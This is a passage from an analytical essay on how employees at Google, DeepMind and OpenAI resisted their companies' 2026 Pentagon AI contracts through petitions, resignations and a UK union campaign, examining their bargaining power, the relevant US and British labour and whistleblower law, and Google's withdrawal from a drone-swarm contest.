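The two groups of employees also wanted different things. OpenAI's critics could attack specific wording in a contract that the company had publicly announced and defended, and Altman could satisfy some of them by changing that wording. Google's signatories wanted no classified contracts. One organiser said the company must reject such work "entirely for now" because the limits Google was proposing were technically unenforceable. The organisers pointed to a Pentagon policy against letting outsiders impose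 controls on its AI systems.

They were right that Google could not enforce a limit by watching what the military did. Anthropic gave Lin undisputed evidence that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. But the Pentagon went to extraordinary lengths to remove two limits that Anthropic could not enforce, which suggests that written prohibitions have some value. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official told to break one has grounds to object. The Pentagon may, however, have cared less about the two uses than about the principle that suppliers don't set rules for it.

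So the employees might have gained more by demanding a binding clause on surveillance, which OpenAI had shown the Pentagon would accept. That would have been much less than they sought, and some of them would not have considered it a victory.

### Why refusing was harder than in 2018

Anthropic's punishment gave Google a reason to sign that it did not have in 2018, and the courts had not yet removed that reason. Lin had suspended most of the penalties in March, but on 8 April, less than three weeks before Google signed, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. A cautious lawyer at Google could not have promised management that refusing was safe. After February the Pentagon had little need to threaten Google itself, and no public report describes it doing so.

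Google also had more defence business at risk than in 2018, when it was trying to enter the market. In December 2022 it had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Managers weighing the April letter had to consider that business as well as the new deal.

Other companies had worked on Maven too, but this time OpenAI and xAI had already publicly accepted the disputed terms, and by early May Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar ones. Google could tell its staff that refusing would not keep AI off classified networks. It could also expect less bad publicity than OpenAI, which had gone first and drawn most of the anger. The DeepMind researcher suspected that management was simply hoping people had moved on.

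The government's penalty and the rivals' contracts made it easier for Google to sign. Secrecy makes it harder for employees to challenge the contract later, because they and journalists are unlikely to get the kind of evidence that led Microsoft to act against Unit 8200.

Soldiers, officials and contractors will still disclose some information. The Decoder reports that the current version of Maven, which the software company Palantir sells, used Claude to help select targets in the conflict with Iran. But a developer that seeks such information takes a risk. According to Lin's order, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael's memorandum recommending the designation nevertheless listed the question among the reasons to treat Anthropic as a threat.

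## Resignation and the bargaining power of scarce researchers

The thousand or so Google employees who signed the April letter could keep working afterwards, so the letter alone did the company little harm. A resignation does more harm because the employer has to replace the person or do without. Demis Hassabis recommended this tactic in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes. He said there were too few AI researchers to go around, so they should "vote with their feet" and not work with companies whose results they disagreed with. Several members of his own laboratory did so in 2026, but Google kept its Pentagon contract.

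### Why researchers should have leverage

Belfield judged the bargaining power of AI workers by five factors from research on unions, and found four of them favourable to workers in 2020. AI companies sell products that need constant upkeep, so they cannot easily wait out a dispute. They depend on highly skilled workers who are hard to replace. Demand for them exceeded supply, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI workers were also fairly willing to act together. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few technology workers belonged to unions.

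Belfield expected some of the conditions behind researchers' bargaining power to change. Universities were training more researchers, and companies that moved from research to routine implementation might need less skilled staff. But demand could grow as fast as supply, so Belfield left open whether researchers or their employers would gain.

By 2026 most employees seem to have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff, and that companies thought AI might even replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also said that automation was shrinking headcounts and making protest harder. Belfield's analysis did not consider that AI might replace the workers who build it.

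The most sought-after researchers have more bargaining power than other employees. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team from his company, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left Google again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

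### What researchers said they would do

Scarcity gives researchers leverage only if management believes they might leave. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9% opposed it.

The surveyed researchers' objections depended heavily on the type of military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

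People can say in a survey that they would resign without having to do it. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they were more likely than the others to work in universities, few of which would ask them to build weapons. In a small British survey cited by Belfield, 16% of those working in AI said they had actually left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

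Both surveys date from 2019, before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and before the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. They show that Maven's opponents had wide support in their profession at the time, but they are a poor guide to opinion now.

### When departures should change a decision

In principle, the threat of departures should change management's mind when signing a contract would cost more in lost staff than refusing it would cost in lost business and government anger. As an inequality:

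*p × C > V + G*

*C* is the cost of losing the people who threaten to leave, and *p* is how much more likely management thinks they are to leave if it signs the contract. *V* is what the contract is worth to the company, and *G* is the expected cost of offending the government by refusing.

Outsiders don't know any of these quantities for Google, so the values here are assumptions. *V* is $200 million, the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, generously counted as all profit. *G* is $250 million, based on a 5% chance that refusal leads to penalties costing Google $5 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then $450 million.

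Suppose also that replacing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million, which is two years' pay at the top of Belfield's range, and that management expects half of those who threaten to leave to do so. For an irreplaceable leader, suppose the loss would cost $2 billion, which is what Google paid for Shazeer and part of his team, and that management sees a one in four chance that the leader will leave.

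| | 100 ordinary engineers | One irreplaceable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if all of them leave | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Chance that each leaves because of the contract | 50% | 25% |
| Expected cost of signing | $50 million | $500 million |
| Cost of refusing | $450 million | $450 million |

The engineers' threat is far too weak to work. More than 900 of them would have to make it, or more than 400 if there were no risk of government penalties. The leader's threat works, but narrowly. It fails if losing the leader would cost only $1 billion, which is quite possible since Google's $2 billion paid for more than one person, or if the chance of penalties is 10% instead of 5%.

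Google's Maven contract is a useful check on this reasoning. Google was getting $15 million from it, and had much less reason to fear punishment in 2018. If each of the 4,000 signatories had a 1% chance of leaving, and each departure cost Google $1 million, the expected cost was $40 million. That is more than the original contract was worth, but less than the $125–150 million a year that Google might have earned later. The inequality leaves out bad publicity, which probably made up much of the difference.

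### Turner's attempt to recruit Jeff Dean

Alex Turner reached much the same conclusion about engineers without calculating it. After federal immigration officers killed two people in January 2026, Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the relevant agencies. As the Pentagon pressured AI companies, he broadened the campaign to include Google's military negotiations.

Turner rejected all the usual tactics, including a mass resignation, which he doubted he could organise anyway. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he guessed that its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He thought Google would not care if 100 "random research engineers" quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars. He reasoned that it might be enough for ten stars to resign, and then decided that one might be enough.

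He also saw that management could break up a large group by offering the more senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. This is a serious problem for mass resignation. It also lowers *C* in the inequality, because an employee's threat to leave costs the company no more than the bonus that would keep them.

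Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised the January killings and mass surveillance. When Turner first wrote to him in February, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, but none of them replied.

On 26 February Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people responded with a heart, and he privately asked them to sign a petition to Dean. By his count, the petition had about 250 signatures within a day or two. Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026) reported more than 100 signatures on 27 February.

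Turner then asked Dean to sign the amicus brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean did. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the Google signatures had added to some Pentagon officials' fears that Google might back out of a deal, as it had with Maven. Turner believes the brief helped to stall the negotiations. If it did, employees briefly delayed a contract by worrying the customer, without persuading their own management.

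Turner and Dean met for lunch on 17 March. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai he would leave if Google signed, and several other senior employees had indicated they would back Dean if he took a stand. Turner had also drafted a contract framework with a review body, but Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed. He sent the framework to Hassabis in April, but Google signed its deal before anyone senior had evaluated his proposal.

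Much of this story depends on Turner's word. Press reports confirm that employees petitioned Dean, and Dean's signature on the brief is public. But Turner is the only public source for:

- the final number of signatures;
- Dean's advice in February;
- the lunch and what Dean declined there;
- the unnamed senior employees' promises of support;
- Hassabis's response to the framework.

Turner says he left out private remarks he had no permission to quote, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his characterisations and should "weight them accordingly".

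Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding limits. This inference is weaker than the rest of his account, since Pichai could have disbelieved such a threat or decided that refusing the Pentagon would be worse than losing Dean. Turner is still probably right, because Dean stayed for more than three months after Google signed, which would have been odd if management had ignored his ultimatum.

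If Dean made no threat, this episode doesn't show whether one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal, but it does suggest that such people are hard to recruit to a protest. The people a company most needs to keep tend to have senior posts, a lot of its stock, and projects they want to finish. Dean had a record of speaking out, so he was more likely to join than most.

### The resignations of 2026

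Turner left Google on 9 June without another job. He writes that once the company had signed, he "just couldn't do any more work".

That month René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the Pentagon deal. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that he called the decision "unavoidable". eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reported that he agreed to stay until the end of August to hand over his projects, but said he would immediately stop any work on AI systems that the deal might cover. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August "multiple employees" had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning.

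More people left in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) excerpts a BBC report based on interviews with several workers who had resigned from DeepMind or were about to. One of them, the researcher Andreas Kirsch, considered Google's oversight too weak for military and classified work, and also for developing superintelligence safely. Google could not have met the second objection by dropping one contract.

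Sofia Liguori, who resigned on 20 October, had spent many months trying to change Google from inside. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient and knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined in 2023. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), after returning from maternity leave in August 2025 she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

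The senior employee's resignation from OpenAI over the Pentagon agreement coincided with the customer boycott, so we can't attribute much of the change in terms to the resignation.

These numbers are very small. DeepMind had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by TIME's estimate that nearly 200 signatories were 5% of the laboratory. In the survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. If that share of DeepMind's staff had resigned, more than 1,200 people would have left. The comparison is loose because Google's deal is not a decision to build such weapons, but the gap is still very large.

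Some people no doubt left without giving a reason. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the company's change of position had left. Quiet departures still hurt Google, but in 2026 management could easily attribute them to other causes, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several top researchers had moved to rival laboratories.

The known resignations at Google also came too late to affect the April deal. Once a company has signed a contract, it can no longer keep employees by turning that contract down, though it might still worry about losing more people over the next one. The Maven resignations came before Google had decided whether to renew. In 2026 the negotiations were secret, so most employees had no clear occasion to threaten to leave before the deal was signed.

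Researchers also now find it harder to escape military work by changing employers, since most of Google's main rivals have accepted similar terms. A researcher who leaves Google for one of them hurts Google, but may then improve a different model for the same customer. Anthropic is the exception, but even it had refused only two uses.

### Dean's departure

On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that he wanted to "try something new". He was founding a company with three other senior Google researchers. GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave* describes the company's plan to automate scientific research with software that proposes, runs and evaluates thousands of experiments.

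*The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, as saying that the Pentagon deal may have contributed to Dean's departure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought this was possible. Neither cited any statement by Dean, and wanting to start a company is a good reason to leave after 27 years.

Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his 2018 pledge, while acknowledging that no public information linked the departure to the deal. This reading is generous because, although Dean did stop working on Gemini, Google is a founding investor in his new company, will supply its cloud computing, and will collaborate with it on research into machine-learning systems.

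Dean's exit does support one part of Turner's reasoning. WIRED, which Turner quotes, reported that Pichai held several meetings to try to persuade Dean and his colleagues to stay. Pichai evidently wanted to keep them, so Dean probably had leverage in March. But by August Dean was leaving, by his own account, for the freedom of a startup, and Pichai could not have kept him by cancelling a contract.

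### Whether dissenters should stay

Hirschman worried that exit removes the best critics, and that worry applies to these resignations. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the original mission could leave, and that there was "a pipeline of people" early in their careers to replace them. New recruits will know about the Pentagon deal when they apply, so they will probably object to it less.

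Losing someone senior does more damage. A Google employee told Field that Dean had been one of the few powerful people at the company still willing to speak publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean's name on the amicus brief mattered because he was Google's chief scientist, and anyone who wants to organise a similar effort there will have to find somebody else.

Turner rejects the argument that employees should stay and steer the company, asking "What steering?" He argues that the April deal may have been the clearest test Gemini's developers will ever face, and that the employees who objected did not get any binding provisions. He adds that staying after breaking a public pledge teaches governments and employers to ignore the next one.

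The second argument is better. Management's estimate of *p* depends on what objectors have done before, and if they always stay, management will eventually treat their threats as empty. The first argument draws a broad conclusion from one failure. Turner concedes that people inside Google may have prevented something worse, and he credits an internal ethics review with stopping the company's bid for a Pentagon drone contract, which reviewers can't do after they resign.

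Which side is right therefore depends a good deal on the job. An ethics reviewer or a chief scientist loses influence by leaving. Liguori had little influence to lose, since her manager would not let her raise Nimbus at a team meeting. She told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from the inside, but that the mental toll had become too great.

Resigning also gave her a larger audience, but Google could have sued her for breaking its lifetime ban on criticising the company. In early November, about two weeks after she left and spoke out, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against former employees who criticise it. This did not change Google's military contracts, but researchers who quit DeepMind's London office over such contracts can now say so with less fear of a lawsuit.

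## Dismissals, legal protection and the union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind employees can still lose their jobs for protesting, though they can now criticise the company after they leave with less fear of a lawsuit. Google and Microsoft have dismissed nearly 60 employees since 2024 over protests against their Israeli contracts. American law gives staff little protection when they object to a customer. DeepMind's London staff are trying to use a British law that lets a union force an employer to negotiate, but they couldn't use it to make Google discuss the Pentagon.

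### Whom the companies dismissed

Google dismissed 28 employees the day after the Nimbus sit-ins of April 2024. It dismissed about 20 more the following week, and the campaign No Tech for Apartheid put the total at roughly 50. Google said protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and stopped colleagues from working. The campaign replied that some of those dismissed had been bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings.

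Microsoft dismissed fewer people, a few at a time. It dismissed Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed over the campus vigil in October 2024, saying only that it had followed internal policy. In April 2025 it dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, who had interrupted a speech at the company's anniversary event, and made a second protester leave immediately although she had already given notice. CNBC reported the company's view that Aboussad could have raised her concerns with a manager but had instead sought maximum disruption. Microsoft dismissed another engineer that May for interrupting Nadella. In August it dismissed four people after the encampment and the occupation of Brad Smith's office, citing serious breaches of its policies.

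Most employers would dismiss someone for occupying the president's office, whatever the cause. The vigil is harder to judge because the organisers said it resembled charity events that Microsoft had allowed. If they are right, employees can't easily tell which protests will get them dismissed, and some will avoid even mild ones.

Nobody seems to have lost a job at either company merely for signing a letter, but a third of the signatories of Google's April 2026 letter withheld their names. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of the BBC's report on the DeepMind resignations, quotes Sofia Liguori as saying that people at Google feel watched and fear reprisals and damage to their careers. Google told the BBC that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. Both accounts could be accurate, because a policy against retaliation does little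 to reassure someone who fears a slightly worse performance rating, when it would be very hard to prove that a petition was the reason.

### Fewer places to organise

The Maven protest spread through mailing lists and staff meetings, and Google has since restricted both. In November 2019 it made its weekly all-staff meeting monthly, and it has also closed many of the lists. After the 2024 sit-ins, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

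Microsoft went further for a time. The Verge reported in May 2025 that the company was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide". Microsoft said it wanted to reduce political messages to tens of thousands of people who had not asked for them. Such messages are a nuisance in a large company, but the filter could also block an engineer's email asking a colleague how the Israeli military uses Azure.

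Employees also have trouble organising against a deal when they don't know how close it is. According to Turner, senior managers insisted Google would not cave in to the Pentagon, and the company then signed "quietly".

Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Staff who expect more cuts have good reason not to annoy their managers, but the layoffs also gave people a reason to join a union. According to CWU's *Google Workers*, hundreds of British employees signed letters in 2023 about how Google was handling redundancies, and interest in unions has grown since then. DeepMind's researchers are less at risk of layoffs than most. Steinhorn reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years, because its personnel department worries more about people leaving.

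### When American law protects a protest

Most American employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids dismissing employees for acting together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. To get this protection, people who protest against a military contract have to meet four conditions:

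1. They are employees as the Act defines them. It excludes supervisors and managers, so it probably does not cover many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter.
2. They act together, or one of them acts on behalf of others.
3. Their aim has to do with their own interests as employees.
4. They don't use methods that forfeit the protection.

Employees' objections to a customer usually have difficulty meeting the third condition. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign together on matters outside their own workplace, such as the minimum wage. It added that the Act does not protect causes too remote from their interests as employees.

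Employees who demand that Google stop serving the Israeli military because of what happens to Palestinians are probably not legally protected, since the demand is about other people's lives. They have a much better chance of protection if they demand that Google tell engineers when their work is for a weapon, or let them refuse it, because that is about their own jobs. Many protests combine the two kinds of demand. In the HoloLens letter, Microsoft employees complained both that the headset would help soldiers kill and that they had never agreed to develop weapons.

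Sit-ins fail the fourth condition more often than petitions do. In 1939, the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* that an employer could dismiss strikers who had seized its factory. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears these cases, is more lenient about short, peaceful stoppages that let other people keep working. This is one reason Google and its former employees disagree about whether the sit-ins obstructed anyone.

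Employees may also lose legal protection if they criticise their employer publicly. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An engineer who publicly condemns Gemini's military use would be safer if the statement also dealt with working conditions.

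Cases brought by dismissed technology workers have not established how these rules apply to a protest against a customer. In 2020 Amazon dismissed two designers who had criticised its climate policy and the safety of its warehouses during the pandemic. The board's staff found merit in their complaint, and Amazon settled in 2021 and paid them lost wages. Their case was stronger than the Nimbus protesters', because warehouse safety is plainly a working condition. The board's lawyers also took up the cases of Google employees dismissed in 2019, some of whom had campaigned against the company's work for the American border agency. Those cases do not seem to have led to a ruling on whether such a campaign is protected.

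Employees dismissed after the Nimbus sit-ins also filed a complaint. They argued that their protest was peaceful and directly connected to their working conditions, and the campaign had indeed demanded better treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. No ruling on the merits seems to have been published, so anyone planning a protest can't be sure how the board would rule. For most of 2025, it had too few members to decide cases.

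### Whether California's whistleblower rules help

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026, but it gives almost no protection to an employee who objects to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. The law protects disclosures about "catastrophic risk", roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help in making a biological weapon, or conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a person did it.

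The definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover the Pentagon's lawful use of an autonomous weapon, even if the weapon seemed to fit the last description. An "any lawful use" contract requires the Pentagon to use the model lawfully, so an employee would have to show that the Pentagon was breaking the law, usually without being able to see how it was using the model.

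That exclusion does not cover foreign governments, so a disclosure about Israel's military could in theory qualify. But the protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. It also covers only reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so someone who goes to a journalist can't rely on it.

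California's older whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees, but only when they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. It might therefore protect someone who reports that an agency is using Gemini for illegal surveillance, but it does not cover moral objections to surveillance that the employee believes is legal.

British whistleblowing law is somewhat broader. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose, in the public interest, information that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. It also voids any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure, so DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism could not lawfully have stopped a researcher from reporting a crime. A researcher with evidence that Gemini was too unreliable for choosing targets might be protected on the health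 or safety ground, though the conditions are stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer. The Act does not protect a general moral objection to working for an army.

### DeepMind's union campaign

The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI Principles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. The two unions involved, CWU and Unite, had also been seeking recognition across Google's British offices. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* is about pay, hours and holidays and does not mention armies.

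DeepMind staff attached ethical demands to their May 2026 request. They wanted an individual right to refuse projects and an independent ethics oversight body. They also wanted Google to restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using its AI. A researcher quoted in Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, hoped for a seat in ethics reviews, in model release decisions, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

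CWU announced that 98% had voted for the request in a ballot limited to its members at DeepMind, but it did not say how many members it had there. Google correctly said that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted.

The unions gave Google ten working days to reply, and it replied on 19 May. It declined to bargain "collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a further 20 working days for negotiation, which the two sides could extend. The unions had little choice but to accept, because under the official guide to the process, *Statutory Recognition*, a union that rejects an employer's prompt offer of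 Acas talks can't then apply for compulsory recognition.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its personnel and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind had also argued that unions were undemocratic, but that this persuaded few people.

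Two of the organisers told Steinhorn that they drew partly on Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which avoided visible leaders. Having no visible leaders makes a campaign harder to stop by dismissing someone. It may also make undecided colleagues harder to win over, because they might want to know who would negotiate for them.

On 12 November CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for compulsory recognition. The employees leading the campaign emailed all of DeepMind's British staff the same day, urging them to vote in a ballot the organisers expected in the coming months.

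Accounts differ on how certain that ballot is. On 1 December Steinhorn described an "upcoming union election", but according to Bot Mutiny's summary, WIRED described an application asking the committee to confirm that the unions had enough support to trigger one. WIRED's version fits the legal process better, because the committee has to accept an application before it can order a ballot, and Steinhorn mentions neither a committee decision nor a date for the vote.

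### How much support the unions need

The unions applied after the rules on recognition had been eased. Until April 2026 they would have had to show that most of the workers concerned were likely to favour recognition, and then win a ballot with a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of everyone eligible. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, records that the test of likely support and the 40% threshold have been removed. The unions now need 10% of the workers as members for the committee to accept the application. If more than half are members, the committee normally grants recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it orders a ballot, which the side with more votes wins.

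Bot Mutiny gives the size of the group as roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn as 1,200 employees.

| | 1,000 workers | 1,200 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed for the committee to accept the application | 100 | 120 |
| Members needed for recognition without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed if half the workers vote | 251 | 301 |
| Yes votes needed if 80% vote | 401 | 481 |
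| Minimum yes votes under the old 40% rule | 400 | 480 |

With a turnout of 50%, the unions could win with 251 votes, about 150 fewer than under the old rules. That looks attainable, since nearly 200 people signed the DeepMind letter of May 2024. But that letter was also open to staff outside London, and the unions would need support from people who have never signed anything. Google can no longer benefit from people not voting, as it could under the 40% rule, and will have to persuade them to vote no.

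Even a union with 501 members might have to win a ballot. The committee must hold one if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations, if a significant number of members credibly say they don't want the union to bargain for them, or if the way people joined raises doubts about what they want.

The figures could also change if the committee redraws the group. It must put effective management ahead of every other consideration, and Google could argue that a group limited to product-focused roles splits up teams that work together. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025 26*, the committee had to decide a group's boundaries in 13 cases that year and accepted the union's proposal in nine. But Google can't dilute the vote by hiring, because only people who were in the group on the day of the application can vote.

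If each stage took its full standard time, with no extensions, the ballot would come in late February 2027. The standard times are 10 working days to accept the application, 30 to settle the group, 10 for notice and 20 to hold the vote. It could easily take longer. CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the case ended more than a year later, when the committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

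Losing could delay another attempt by the unions, because once the committee accepts an application, the same union can't apply again for substantially the same group of workers for three years. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier case involving CWU, Unite and Google. That case would block the DeepMind application only if the committee had accepted the earlier application and the two groups were substantially the same.

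A competing union could be another obstacle. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let the union Prospect recruit in its British offices, including King's Cross, under a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. If two unions apply for recognition for overlapping groups of workers, and each has at least 10% of the workers as members, the Central Arbitration Committee must reject both applications. Nothing suggests that Prospect plans to apply for recognition at DeepMind, but its arrival could complicate the campaign by CWU and Unite even if Google opposed neither union.

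### What acceptance would change for staff

If the committee accepts the application, DeepMind's organisers will get some of the access to colleagues that Google's employees lost when the mailing lists closed. The unions can ask for meetings with the workers, and for an independent person, paid by the unions, to send their material to every worker in the group. Google must supply the workers' names and home addresses, but the unions never see them. The unions must make either request within five working days of acceptance.

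From the same moment, Google may not dismiss, discipline or threaten anyone in order to influence the outcome, or offer people money for their votes. If Google broke these rules and then disobeyed an order to put things right, the committee could declare the unions recognised without a vote. If Google dismissed a union official to influence the outcome, the committee could declare recognition immediately.

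These rules protect an employee who campaigns for the union, but they would not protect the same employee for occupying an office to protest Nimbus, unless Google was using the occupation as an excuse to weaken the union.

### What Google would have to negotiate about

Recognition imposed by the committee covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else that both sides agree to include. Google argued that staff could not negotiate over contracts and technologies. The law cannot force Google to negotiate over these, but Google could agree to do so.

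Even on pay, the law requires Google to negotiate but not to agree. The committee can impose a bargaining procedure, and a court can order Google to follow it. A recognised union can also ask for information it needs for bargaining, but a union that bargains over pay would have a weak claim to see the text of a Pentagon contract.

The right to refuse projects is the demand closest to ordinary bargaining, because it concerns what an employer can require a worker to do. Google could write it into employment contracts without giving up any customer, and it would then be harder to remove than the AI Principles were. The weapons ban and the oversight body would limit Google's business as a whole, so management has much more reason to resist them.

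Because Google has to discuss pay, a union could offer to accept a smaller rise in return for a right of refusal. That would test how much DeepMind's researchers care about the issue, and those who joined the union because of pay or redundancies might object. The vote itself could also influence management. If 600 people in London voted for a union whose organisers talk mainly about military contracts, Google would learn more about how strongly staff there feel than it has from any letter.

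### Whether DeepMind's staff could strike

Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before resigning, told Steinhorn that AI companies can't afford strikes, but that DeepMind's staff were not close to striking. According to Nolan, the campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Under changes listed in *Trade union requirements*, a government guide, British employers can't fairly dismiss employees for taking part in a lawful strike, however long it lasts. Previously, this protection could run out after 12 weeks. But the union must first hold a proper ballot, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. Researchers who stopped work on Gemini without meeting these conditions would run a much greater risk of dismissal.

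A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would probably be unlawful. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

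DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly that kind of term, a right of refusal. If Google rejected it, the union could argue that it was striking over conditions of employment. A later judge, Lord Cross, warned in a 1982 case that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a suitable clause. The union's case would be stronger if many members actually wanted to use the right, and if the union was prepared to end the strike once Google granted it, even with the Pentagon contract still in force.

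## Whether dissent changes ethics reviews and risk assessments

Employee protests have had some effect on how Google and Microsoft screen contracts, though for Google this is mostly inference. There is almost no evidence that they have changed how any developer tests its models for military use. Choosing contracts and assessing a model's dangers are separate decisions. A right of refusal, for example, would let a DeepMind researcher decline to work on a military project, but it would not require Google to measure how often Gemini picks the wrong target.

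### Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that turns a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for a swarm of drones. Its entry was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to company records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

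The official reason in those records was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that Google wanted to concentrate on work where its models are most effective, but did not address questions about an ethics review, according to the longer version of the article in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Both explanations could be true, but the ethics review probably mattered too, although nobody has published its findings. Google had found the staff to enter the contest only weeks earlier. It also wanted more work from a customer that was already quarrelling with Anthropic over ethical limits, so "resourcing" was a tactful reason to give.

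The employees' letter of 27 April cannot have caused the withdrawal, which happened more than ten weeks earlier. The joint letter with OpenAI's staff was also too late, by about two weeks. News of the withdrawal came out on the day of the deal, and the headline of The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* mistakenly puts the withdrawal itself on that day. There is also no sign of a quieter protest. It is unclear how many people at Google knew about the entry, and several of those who worked on it were disappointed when the company pulled out.

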